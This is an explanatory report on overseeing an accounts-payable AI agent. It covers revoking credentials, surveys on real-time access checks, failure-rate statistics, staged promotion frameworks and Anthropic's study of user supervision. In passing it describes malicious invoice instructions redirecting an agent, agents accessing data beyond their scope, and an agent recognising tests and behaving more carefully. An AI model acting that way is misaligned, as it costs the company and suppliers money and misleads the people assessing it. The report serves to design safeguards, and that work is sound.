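The company could store a hash of each approved component, including the instructions and tool descriptions, and check the current components against these hashes at the start of each task. If one differed, the agent could go back to proposing payments for an employee to make until it had passed the relevant tests. If the company reaches the model over the internet, this check would not detect the supplier sending its requests to a different version. To look for that, the company could run the same small set of test invoices every week.

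The test cases may need updating too. When Cursor changed the categories of behaviour its reviewer had to recognise, the team relabelled its examples or rebuilt the test set. Otherwise, they would have judged the new reviewer by an outdated standard.

### Revoking a credential and ending a session

If a check reveals a serious problem, the company has to stop an agent that may be in the middle of its work. Revoking its credential does not necessarily end a session that is already running.

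Suppose the agent opens a one-hour session with the bank at 10:00, and the bank checks the credential only at the start. At 10:15 the security team notices that malicious instructions in an invoice have redirected the agent, and revokes the credential. The session stays open until 11:00, so at 50 payments an hour the agent could make another 37.

Ending the session would stop those payments, but the agent could use its credential to open another session. The team has to end the session and revoke the credential, then look for payments already in a queue or at the bank, because neither step cancels them.

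Checking every action makes it easier to stop an agent. On each request, Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch, a setting that staff can use to stop the agent. Once staff use it, the agent loses its authority at its next action, even if its credential is valid for several more minutes. In Rhodes and Kang's system, a revocation takes effect when someone records it and does not invalidate earlier actions, so an auditor can tell which payments were still authorised.

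In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 49% of organisations disabled identities or revoked tokens, 42% shut down the computing environment where the agent ran, and only 33% changed access policies in real time, according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents*. Aembit, which sells access management for software and agents, commissioned the survey.

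The accounts-payable company should practise stopping the agent before it needs to. It could start a harmless test session, give the order to stop, and measure how long the agent can still act afterwards.

### Delinea's survey of real-time checks

In a survey separate from its study of finance leaders, Delinea (2026) asked 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees how their organisations control AI. The respondents worked in eight countries, at organisations that already used AI and had at least 500 employees. Nearly all the organisations (99.7%) had a formal policy on which data AI tools and agents could access, but only about half checked access against the policy in real time.

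Delinea also asked about six environments. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?* lists them as cloud storage, online applications, internal databases, file servers, software release systems, and Kubernetes, which manages applications on servers. Delinea found that 47% of organisations had no enforcement at the moment of action in at least two of these environments.

Organisations were often late to notice an agent exceeding its scope. Clubic reports that 19% noticed as it happened, while Delinea reports that 55% took a full day or longer. A day's delay at the accounts-payable company would cover 400 payments.

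According to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 42% of the IT and security leaders surveyed said their organisations had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Some organisations could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the session.

In a Delinea survey, 87% of IT leaders reported that an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Help Net Security describes these cases as "reported or suspected", and Clubic adds that about three quarters of the 87% had confirmed them, which would be about 65% of the leaders surveyed. As a remedy, Delinea recommends authorising agents' actions as they happen, which its own software does.

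*New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), from Cequence Security, which also sells protection for agents, found even fewer real-time checks. In its survey of IT and security leaders, 34% of organisations evaluated an agent's authorisation when it attempted a specific action, and 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. The difference between Delinea's 51% and Cequence's 34% may come from how the surveys worded their questions. An organisation that checks access in real time when an agent connects to a database might answer yes to Delinea's question, even if it doesn't check what the agent does there.

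Cequence Security also found that organisations had paused, discontinued or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, and that many of these pilots left working credentials behind. Checks on an agent's current work would not reveal those credentials until somebody used one, so an organisation also has to search its list of agents for pilots that have ended and revoke their access.

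## How much a record without failures proves

Suppose nobody finds a failure in the accounts-payable agent's first twelve weeks, during which it handles 24,000 payments and 36 changes to bank details. This record puts an upper limit on how often the agent fails, but the limit is much tighter for payments than for bank changes.

### The bound for zero failures

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a single case wrong, and n the number of cases. If p is the same for every case and the cases are independent, the agent gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the company rules out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the solution of

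(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 24,000 clean payments, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 8,000. For 36 clean bank changes, it is about 8%. These are 95% confidence bounds, which means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a record. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent's failure rate is below the bound.

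Both bounds allow about three failures every twelve weeks (24,000 ÷ 8,000 and 8% of 36), but three wrong bank accounts could cost the company far more than three wrong payments.

To show that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 1,000 bank changes wrong, the company would need 2,995 changes in a row without an error. At three a week, that would take about 19 years. Some work requires an even lower error rate. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, puts the tolerable chance of damaging an existing service at around 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

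A single failure increases the number of runs needed to show that a failure rate is low. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, or 77 runs with one. If one of the 36 bank changes had been wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 8% to about 12.5%.

### Limits of proof by operation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, if the rate was similar to that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving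 alone cannot prove the cars safe before they go on sale.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another method. They asked what an observer with no earlier knowledge of a program should expect after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

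t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After twelve weeks without a failure, the agent would have a 92% chance (12/13) of getting through the next week without one, but only an even chance of getting through the next twelve. An observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of running another billion without failure.

The observer could start with more confidence, but would need good reasons for it. For example, a supplier might point out that its last five agents all proved reliable. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for this case, again assuming no earlier knowledge, gives the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of being reliable if all n earlier products were. For five agents, that is 6/7, or about 86%, and even this assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones.

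### Errors that come in groups

The 3/n bound assumes that payments fail independently of one another. But if someone rewrites the agent's instructions badly, many of that day's 400 payments may be wrong for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad (2026) acknowledge in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that independence is at best approximate when software makes one decision after another.

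Survey statisticians use a rough correction for grouped cases. If the cases come in groups of m, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Here r measures how closely outcomes within a group are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the whole group succeeds or fails together.

With 400 payments a day and r = 0.05, the 24,000 payments provide only as much evidence as about 1,146 independent ones. The bound rises from about 0.0125% to about 0.26%, or roughly 1 in 380. If r were 1, the company would in effect have 60 observations, one for each day, and the bound would be about 5%.

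The value of 0.05 is only an illustration. The company can't estimate r from a clean record, because there are no failures to check for clustering. It could look at mistakes from the pilot, or calculate the bound for several values of r. The correction comes from estimating averages in surveys, so it is only approximate for a record with no failures.

### Audit samples

An auditor who can't check all 24,000 payments may check a random sample, and the same equation gives the sample's size. If 5% of payments are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A sample this small is useful for finding a control that often fails, but even if all 59 payments are correct, nearly 1,200 of the 24,000 could still be wrong.

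The earlier example had 24 faulty payments among the 24,000. A random sample of 59 would have less than a 6% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about 2,800 payments (the solution of (1 − n/24,000)²⁴ = 0.05). At 20 minutes each, this would take more than 900 hours, and finding one faulty payment would not reveal the others.

The calculation holds even if all the faulty payments fell on one day, because the auditor chooses at random from payments the agent has already made. But the result applies only to those twelve weeks. Using it to predict the next twelve requires the same assumptions as before.

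If the auditor knows where mistakes are likely, she can find them with far fewer checks. Suppose 1,200 of the payments went to new suppliers or were just under the payment limit, and 18 of the 24 faulty payments were in this group. A random sample of 200 from this group would have a 96% chance of including at least one faulty payment, compared with 18% for a random sample of 200 from all payments. If the auditor guessed badly and the group contained only two faulty payments, the chance would fall to about 31%.

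Sampling by risk makes sense when the aim is to find faults, or when a few cases, such as the 36 bank changes, could cause most of the damage. But the auditor can't use the error rate among risky payments as an estimate for all payments, so she also needs a smaller random sample from the rest.

### How much of the record counts

A clean record proves less if the company would miss some failures. If it would notice only half of all wrong payments, the bound doubles to about 1 in 4,000. In general, if it would notice a share d of failures, the bound is 3/(nd).

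Some failures leave no obvious sign. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) examined agents handling airline customers' requests and found that the runs in which an agent broke the airline's policy produced no tool errors. A company that counted only tool errors would have recorded no failures in those runs.

Other failures take time to appear. A supplier whose money went to a thief might not complain until the invoice is six weeks overdue. Unless the company has phoned the suppliers, the 18 changes to suppliers' bank details from the last six weeks are not yet evidence of success.

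Records should also give the type of each failure. An agent that wrongly escalates an invoice wastes an employee's time, while one that wrongly pays it loses the company money. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log counts failures without giving their type, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was correct. If an employee blocks a change to a supplier's bank details, the company has to ask the supplier whether the request was genuine before it knows whether the agent was wrong to propose the change.

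Changes to the agent or its work reduce the relevant record further. As Littlewood and Strigini point out, a program's reliability always relates to a particular environment, and a test predicts later performance only if its cases are representative. The table shows what would remain of the twelve-week record if the model had changed four weeks ago and 1% of invoices were foreign:

| Part of the record | Clean cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
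|---|---|---|
| All payments | 24,000 | 0.012% |
| Payments by the new model | 8,000 | 0.037% |
| Foreign invoices | 240 | 1.2% |
| All bank changes | 36 | 8.0% |
| Bank changes at least six weeks old | 18 | 15.3% |
| Bank changes by the new model | 12 | 22.1% |

Discarding the old record entirely may be too strict. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give it partial credit when a self-driving car moves to new conditions. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. Before seeing any driving, she is also 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 in each set of conditions. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free cases from the old conditions replace only about 120 from the new ones.

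Their method might help with foreign invoices, but it assumes that the system itself has not changed, and they leave software updates to later work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) covers new versions. In one of its cases, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor is 80% confident that the next version is safer. The new version would still have to drive another 69 million miles to show that it is 100 times safer than human drivers.

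A supplier's claim that a new model is more capable is also not enough reason to be confident in it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that over 24 months of model releases, agents' accuracy improved but their reliability barely did.

### Attackers and recognised tests

The 3/n bound applies to the mix of invoices the company normally receives, but a thief can choose which invoice to send. If one in a million possible invoices would fool the agent, normal use might never reveal it, but a thief who found it could use it repeatedly.

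Tests with hostile invoices give more relevant evidence, but people can easily overestimate how many attacks they cover. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an agent can complete a dangerous multi-step task. In one example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of the task's four steps. They then calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

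Their main method allows up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same test results allow only 10. For the accounts-payable company, the lower figure is more appropriate for a fraud with several steps, because a thief who has got a false supplier onto the file keeps that progress when his next invoice fails.

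The steps may also succeed or fail together. If a thief has a 1 in 100 chance of success at each of two independent steps, his chance of completing both is 1 in 10,000. If the same weakness in the agent determines whether both steps succeed, his chance of completing both is 1 in 100.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that no step is more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Their test cannot confirm this assumption, which would fail if the agent recognised the test and behaved more carefully. Repeating the test would then produce a longer misleading record. The company can make its test invoices look like real ones and compare the agent's behaviour on both. If the agent escalates 4% of real invoices but 15% of similar test invoices, the test results probably do not reflect its normal work.

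### Promoting the agent at the first good result

The head of accounts payable may want to give the agent more authority as soon as the results look good enough. Suppose she requires 59 correct payments in a row and restarts the count after each failure. An agent that gets one payment in 20 wrong would pass this test after about 392 payments on average, which is less than a day's work. It has only a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but it gets another attempt after each failure.

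Waiting for a clean week causes the same problem. An agent that gets 1 in 1,000 payments wrong has about a 14% chance of getting through a week of 2,000 payments without a failure. Over twelve weeks, it has more than an 80% chance of at least one clean week.

She could avoid this by rejecting the agent if it fails any of the first 2,995 cases. She could then look at the results every day without affecting the bound. But an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the 1 in 1,000 standard, would still fail this test about 63% of the time.

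A sequential test allows for both repeated checks and occasional failures. Before the trial, the company chooses a failure rate it would accept and one it would not, such as 1% and 10% for bank changes. The agent starts with a score of 1. After each change, the company multiplies the score by the probability of that result at the acceptable rate, divided by its probability at the unacceptable rate:

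- for a correct change, 0.99/0.90 = 1.1
- for a wrong change, 0.01/0.10 = 0.1

The agent passes when its score reaches 20. If its true failure rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Because the score starts at 1, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The risk of wrongly passing an agent with this failure rate is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks.

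| Failures | Correct changes needed to pass | Time at three changes a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 11 weeks |
| 1 | 56 | 19 weeks |
| 2 | 80 | 28 weeks |

The company can also reject the agent if its score falls to 1/20, which would happen if two of the first 18 changes were wrong.

With no failures, an ordinary test against the 10% rate would need 29 correct changes, so being able to check at any time adds only three. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) similarly finds that a guarantee valid at every check changes the constants in the calculation but not how the required sample grows. Even with a sequential test, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of changes.

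The company has to set the trial's rules, including the sample size and pass mark, in advance. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that choosing either after seeing results requires a new calculation. Repairing the agent after a failure creates a new version, which needs its own trial because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a repair can introduce a new fault. If the company tested ten bad versions in turn, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

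### Reducing the proof needed

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's record on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without many other precautions, which give some confidence before it drives. The writer would rather ask how much driving adds to that confidence, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

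Other safeguards can also lower the standard the record has to meet. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and air bags would still prevent many crashes from being fatal. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, showing that the cars crash no more often than human drivers would take 1.6 million miles without a crash, instead of the 275 million miles without a death needed to show the same for fatalities.

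For the accounts-payable agent, an employee's phone call to the supplier does a similar job. If she catches 90% of the wrong bank details that the agent proposes, the agent can be wrong 1 time in 100 and the company will still make only 1 wrong change in 1,000. Showing that the agent is wrong no more than 1 time in 100 takes 299 clean proposals, or a little under two years instead of 19. The company would also need evidence that she catches at least 90%, for example by having her review 29 invented false requests and catch them all. Each result has 95% confidence, so the company can claim at most 1 wrong change in 1,000 with at least 90% confidence.

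This calculation assumes that the employee is equally likely to catch any of the agent's mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for all of them. A convincing forgery might likewise fool both the agent and the employee.

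Simple software can provide a more predictable safeguard. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a car's machine-learning system with separate safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The accounts-payable company could have its payment program send no more than £2,000 to a new account until the supplier confirms that the first payment arrived.

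Suppose a wrong account would cost £50,000 without the limit, and the company will accept an average loss of £50 per bank change. It would then have to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. With the limit, a rate of 1 in 40 is enough, and 119 clean changes, which would take about 40 weeks, would show this. The company must still test the limit and make sure that a thief can't fake the supplier's confirmation.

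Expanding the agent's authority in stages also helps, because the company needs less evidence for a small next step than for permanent authority. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) argues that deploying a system whose safety is uncertain can be tolerable if its expected safety is acceptable and feedback from real use quickly reduces the uncertainty. The agent could therefore start with low payment limits and build its record while mistakes would cause only small losses. That record may be less relevant once the limits rise, because larger payments give thieves a reason to try harder.

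## Widening and narrowing an agent's authority in stages

After twelve clean weeks, the head of accounts payable could raise the agent's payment limit, let it change bank details without approval, or leave everything as it is. Under staged trust, the company makes such decisions in small steps, following a rule it wrote beforehand. The rule has five parts: the action, the agent's current level of authority, the evidence needed for the next level, the person who decides, and the date or event that ends the grant of authority.

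For payments, the rule might read: "The agent may pay matched invoices up to £5,000. If its first 299 proposals for larger invoices are all correct, the head of accounts payable may raise the limit to £10,000. The permission ends on 31 March, or earlier if the model changes." The end date means somebody has to look at the evidence and renew the permission, so the agent doesn't keep its authority just because nobody thought to question it.

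### Consequence and reversibility

The rule starts with an action because one agent can do things that carry very different risks. Sandhya Arun, chief technology officer of the IT services company Wipro, suggests asking two questions about each action: how bad would a mistake be, and how easily could someone reverse it? The answers give four settings, shown here with examples from the accounts-payable company:

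| | Hard to reverse | Easy to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Serious consequences | A person authorises each action. Example: changing a supplier's bank details | The agent acts within limits, if the company can detect and undo mistakes. Example: scheduling a large payment for Friday, which staff can cancel until then |
| Minor consequences | The agent has narrow permissions and software checks each action first. Example: paying a £1,840 invoice | The agent acts alone within tested limits. Example: assigning an invoice to a department's budget |

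An employee can reverse a change of bank details in seconds by restoring the old account number, but this does not bring back payments that have already gone to a thief. Arun also points out that reversing an action does not necessarily repair the harm.

The company can sometimes move an action into a safer box. If it holds new bank details for five working days and notifies the supplier at its old address, a mistake that the supplier reports in time leads only to a late payment. High volume can move an action into a riskier box. One wrong payment of £1,840 is a minor loss, but 400 in a day would total £736,000, so the company also needs a daily limit.

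Engineering teams already seem to divide work by how easily mistakes can be undone. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) reports a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. Agents commonly look for the causes of failures and adjust alerts, but about a quarter of respondents never let them write new code. Help Net Security's explanation is that a bad alert setting takes a minute to undo, while bad code in a live system is a bigger problem, but engineers may have other reasons, such as preferring to write the code themselves.

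The research firm Forrester found in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that even within accounts payable, the maturity of agents varies widely between processes. A single level of authority for the whole agent would therefore be too strict for some of its work or too loose for the rest.

### Three frameworks for staged trust

Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, proposes a table for security teams with one row for each workflow. It uses five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars, which run from a person doing all the work to the AI acting alone, with audits afterwards. In his example, an agent removes fraudulent emails from employees' mailboxes. It can read the mailboxes safely, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message, so reading and deleting get separate levels.

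Each row also names the person who answers for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or reverse its actions, the harm that remains possible, and the events or date that reopen the decision. Zeltser suggests that an organisation might reduce an agent's autonomy if it removes two legitimate messages in a quarter. A significant change of model could be another reason, because the agent earned its level of autonomy with the old model. The organisation chooses its own triggers and dates, which makes the method adaptable but gives a manager no standard to hold the agent to. Zeltser wrote the method for security work, though he notes that the same columns would suit an agent that pays invoices.

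*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, does set numbers. It names its four levels after human jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | Accuracy needed to reach it | Who approves the promotion | Minimum time before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | Starting level | Starting level | 2 weeks |
| Junior | Recommend actions and carry them out after a person approves | No figure | Technical and business owners | 4 weeks |
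| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | Above 95% | The same owners and the security team | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act alone within its area and escalate unusual cases | Above 99% | All of these and a risk committee | No higher level |

An agent must also pass security checks, show business value and have no critical incidents at its current level. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. A third-party summary by Agentic Trust describes a stricter rule, under which a critical incident at any level sends the agent back to Intern.

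These thresholds fit the accounts-payable agent badly. In four weeks as a Junior, it would propose 8,000 payments and could get nearly 400 wrong while keeping its accuracy above 95%. The rule against critical incidents would stop its promotion only if the company classed one of those mistakes as critical. The agent would also propose 12 bank changes, and all 12 would have to be right because 11 out of 12 is only 92%. Even so, an agent that gets one change in ten wrong would have a 28% chance of passing (0.9¹²).

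The 95% is also ambiguous. One part of the framework describes it as accuracy and another as the share of recommendations that people accept. An employee who approves everything without reading it would give the agent a perfect acceptance rate. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks at Junior level, so an agent could be promoted because its reviewers are tired. To avoid this, the company could have employees decide a sample of cases before they see the agent's proposals.

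Adversarial testing is required only for promotion to Principal. An agent that reads invoices from strangers should undergo it earlier, before it makes any payment.

To support its approach, the Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss involving an automated workflow with too much access. The team gave its new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it recommend actions for four weeks. People approved more than 95% of the recommendations without changes. The Alliance does not report how many recommendations the agent made or how many approved ones later proved wrong. The example also stops at Junior level, so it provides no evidence about when an agent is ready to act alone.

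The framework may still change. The Cloud Security Alliance announced in April 2026 that it had acquired the specification, according to Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Focus on Governance and Assurance for Agentic AI* (2026). In June, the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), a paper on how to apply the framework, for open peer review.

Basware, which sells accounts-payable software, has a product much closer to the invented company's agent. At what it calls Operator level, employees handle exceptions and matters of judgement instead of routing and coding invoices. Basware wants the finance leader who answers for the outcome to control how much the AI is allowed to do. As proof that this works at scale, it cites more than 1 billion AI actions a year for over 6,500 customers. That figure measures use and, without a count of errors, doesn't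 help a customer decide when an agent should move to the next level.

Of the three, only the Agentic Trust Framework sets minimum periods and general pass marks, and little evidence supports its numbers. The accounts-payable company would do better to use Zeltser's columns and set its own thresholds based on how often the agent takes each action and how much a mistake would cost.

### Promotion and demotion for the accounts-payable agent

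In the table below, payments and bank changes advance separately. The numbers are based on how low a failure rate a record with no failures can support. 299 correct cases support a rate below 1%, and 119 support a rate below 2.5%.

| Action and level | What the agent may do | Evidence for the next level | Who decides on the next level | What ends or reduces the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 1 | Propose payments for an employee to approve | Success in the pilot | Head of accounts payable | A new model, or three months without renewal |
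| Payments 2 | Pay matched invoices up to £5,000 | The first 299 proposals for invoices of £5,000 to £10,000 are all correct, and no hostile test invoice succeeds | Head of accounts payable, with the security team | As above, or five wrong payments in a week, or any payment to an account not on file |
| Payments 3 | Pay matched invoices up to £10,000 | No higher level planned | Nobody | As above, or one wrong payment over £5,000 |
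| Bank details 1 | Propose a change, which an employee checks with the supplier by phone | The first 119 proposals are all correct, and the £2,000 limit on new accounts works in a test | Finance director, with the security team | A new model, three months without renewal, or any attempt to avoid approval |
| Bank details 2 | Make the change, with payments to the new account limited to £2,000 until the supplier confirms the first one | No higher level planned | Nobody | As above, or one wrong account |

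The evidence for raising the agent's payment limit comes from larger invoices, because its record on small ones may not predict how well it handles large ones. An £8,000 invoice is more likely than a small one to involve a part delivery or a dispute. Under the current £5,000 limit, the agent already prepares these larger invoices for employees to decide, so the company can collect evidence without letting the agent pay them itself. If 25 arrive each week, a trial of 300 takes twelve weeks.

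An internal auditor should confirm the results before anyone decides on the agent's authority, because the head of accounts payable has a backlog to clear and would naturally like the agent to pass.

Demotion needs less evidence than promotion, since a mistaken demotion wastes only staff time. But people will stop taking a trigger seriously if it goes off too easily. Suppose the company tolerates one wrong payment in 2,000, which averages one a week, and demotes the agent after five or more in a week. If mistakes are independent, the trigger would go off by chance in about 0.4% of weeks, or roughly once in five years. If the error rate rose tenfold, it would go off in 97% of weeks, provided the company noticed the mistakes. Mistakes that come in groups would set it off more often, which is useful because a group usually has a common cause.

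A failure in one action may also be a reason to restrict the other. If a malicious invoice caused the agent to propose a thief's account, the same weakness could affect payments, and the company should reduce both permissions until it knows more. If an employee misread the account number over the phone, the agent's payment limit can stay the same.

The company also has to be able to handle the extra work if it demotes the agent. Returning the agent to Payments 1 would mean nearly seven hours of approvals a day, and a manager without the staff for this will find reasons not to demote it. She could instead lower the agent's limit to £1,000 for a few weeks, so that employees review only the larger invoices.

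The finance director could reasonably leave the agent at Bank details 1 indefinitely rather than promote it. Checking three bank changes a week takes perhaps an hour, while one wrong account could cost £50,000. The trial for Bank details 2 would also last about 40 weeks, and a new model would probably interrupt it.

### Anthropic's study of how users' supervision changes

The best data on how people extend trust to agents comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls by agents that customers built on Claude.

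Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but a user can switch to full auto-approval. Among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic defined a turn as the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops.

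The longest turns also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45, though the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

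Anthropic acknowledges several limits. The data covers one supplier's models over a few months. Claude classified the data, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying sessions to check its classifications. In the sample of tool calls, they could not link one call to the next or see whether a person reviewed the result later. Claude also tended to find human involvement where there was none.

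Experienced users may differ from new ones in other ways. Someone who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and people who were disappointed with it may have stopped using it.

### Better supervision or growing complacency

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, and their higher interruption rate suggests that they are watching it.

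The same figures are also consistent with users becoming complacent. Suppose 10 of 100 turns contain a serious mistake. A new user refuses eight of the mistakes when the agent asks for approval, and interrupts five other turns because she wants to change the task. An experienced user approves everything automatically and interrupts nine turns, only four of which contain a mistake. The interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, but the number of missed mistakes also rises, from two to six. The study's comparison includes interruptions but not refusals or missed mistakes.

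In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, which looks like supervision. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic did not report how these shares change with experience, so it is unclear how much of experienced users' interrupting is supervision.

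The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those the user was watching. In separate data, Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* found low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns.

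People were also less involved in the most complex work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Its explanation, that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the unchecked steps were safe.

The agent's questions may partly make up for this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. An attacker would also design a hostile invoice so that the agent saw no reason to ask.

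The study therefore shows that experienced users supervise differently. To find out whether they supervise better, researchers would still need to count the mistakes that users miss at each level of experience.

Even a favourable answer would describe individual users' habits, not an organisation's policy. A developer who switches on auto-approval can run the code afterwards and can often discard it if it fails. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check like this, and that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as finance. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample appeared to be irreversible, whereas a payments agent routinely takes actions that are hard to reverse. An accounts payable employee who has grown comfortable with the agent should not be able to widen its authority by changing a setting, because she is also risking the company's money and its suppliers' money.

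### VentureBeat's surveys of July and August 2026

Organisations' own plans appear to have moved in the opposite direction. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that support for letting agents change live systems without human review fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, based on two surveys by the technology news outlet VentureBeat.

The headline figure, 56% in August, combines two answers. 32% of respondents said their organisations already allowed certain production changes on the results of automated evaluation alone, for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% said theirs were building systems to allow this within the next year. The figure excludes organisations that do not deploy autonomous agents. Another 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future, up from 20% in July.

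VentureBeat's August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% did not deploy autonomous agents, leaving about 118. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. VentureBeat's samples were not random, because they consisted of readers and panel members who chose to take part, and different people answered each month.

The share of respondents who make the final decision on buying AI also rose, from 44% of the July sample to 53% of the August sample. This probably does not explain the fall in support, because decision-makers were more favourable than other respondents in both months. A larger share of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, support fell from 88% to 61%.

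July may have been unusual. In an earlier wave of the survey, whose results Machine Learning Times reprinted, two-thirds of enterprises allowed such changes or were working towards them. If that wave used a similar base, the share went from about 67% to 75% and then to 56%, and the overall fall is about 11 points rather than 19. A summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations fully trusting automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, while the rate at which approved agents failed customers did not change. Companies rarely change their views that quickly, so at least part of these swings probably reflects differences in who answered.

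The two waves are similar enough to suggest more caution in August, but they do not measure how much the wider market changed or explain why. One possible reason is that 61% of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before launch had, in the previous twelve months, seen at least one AI agent or feature pass those tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed.

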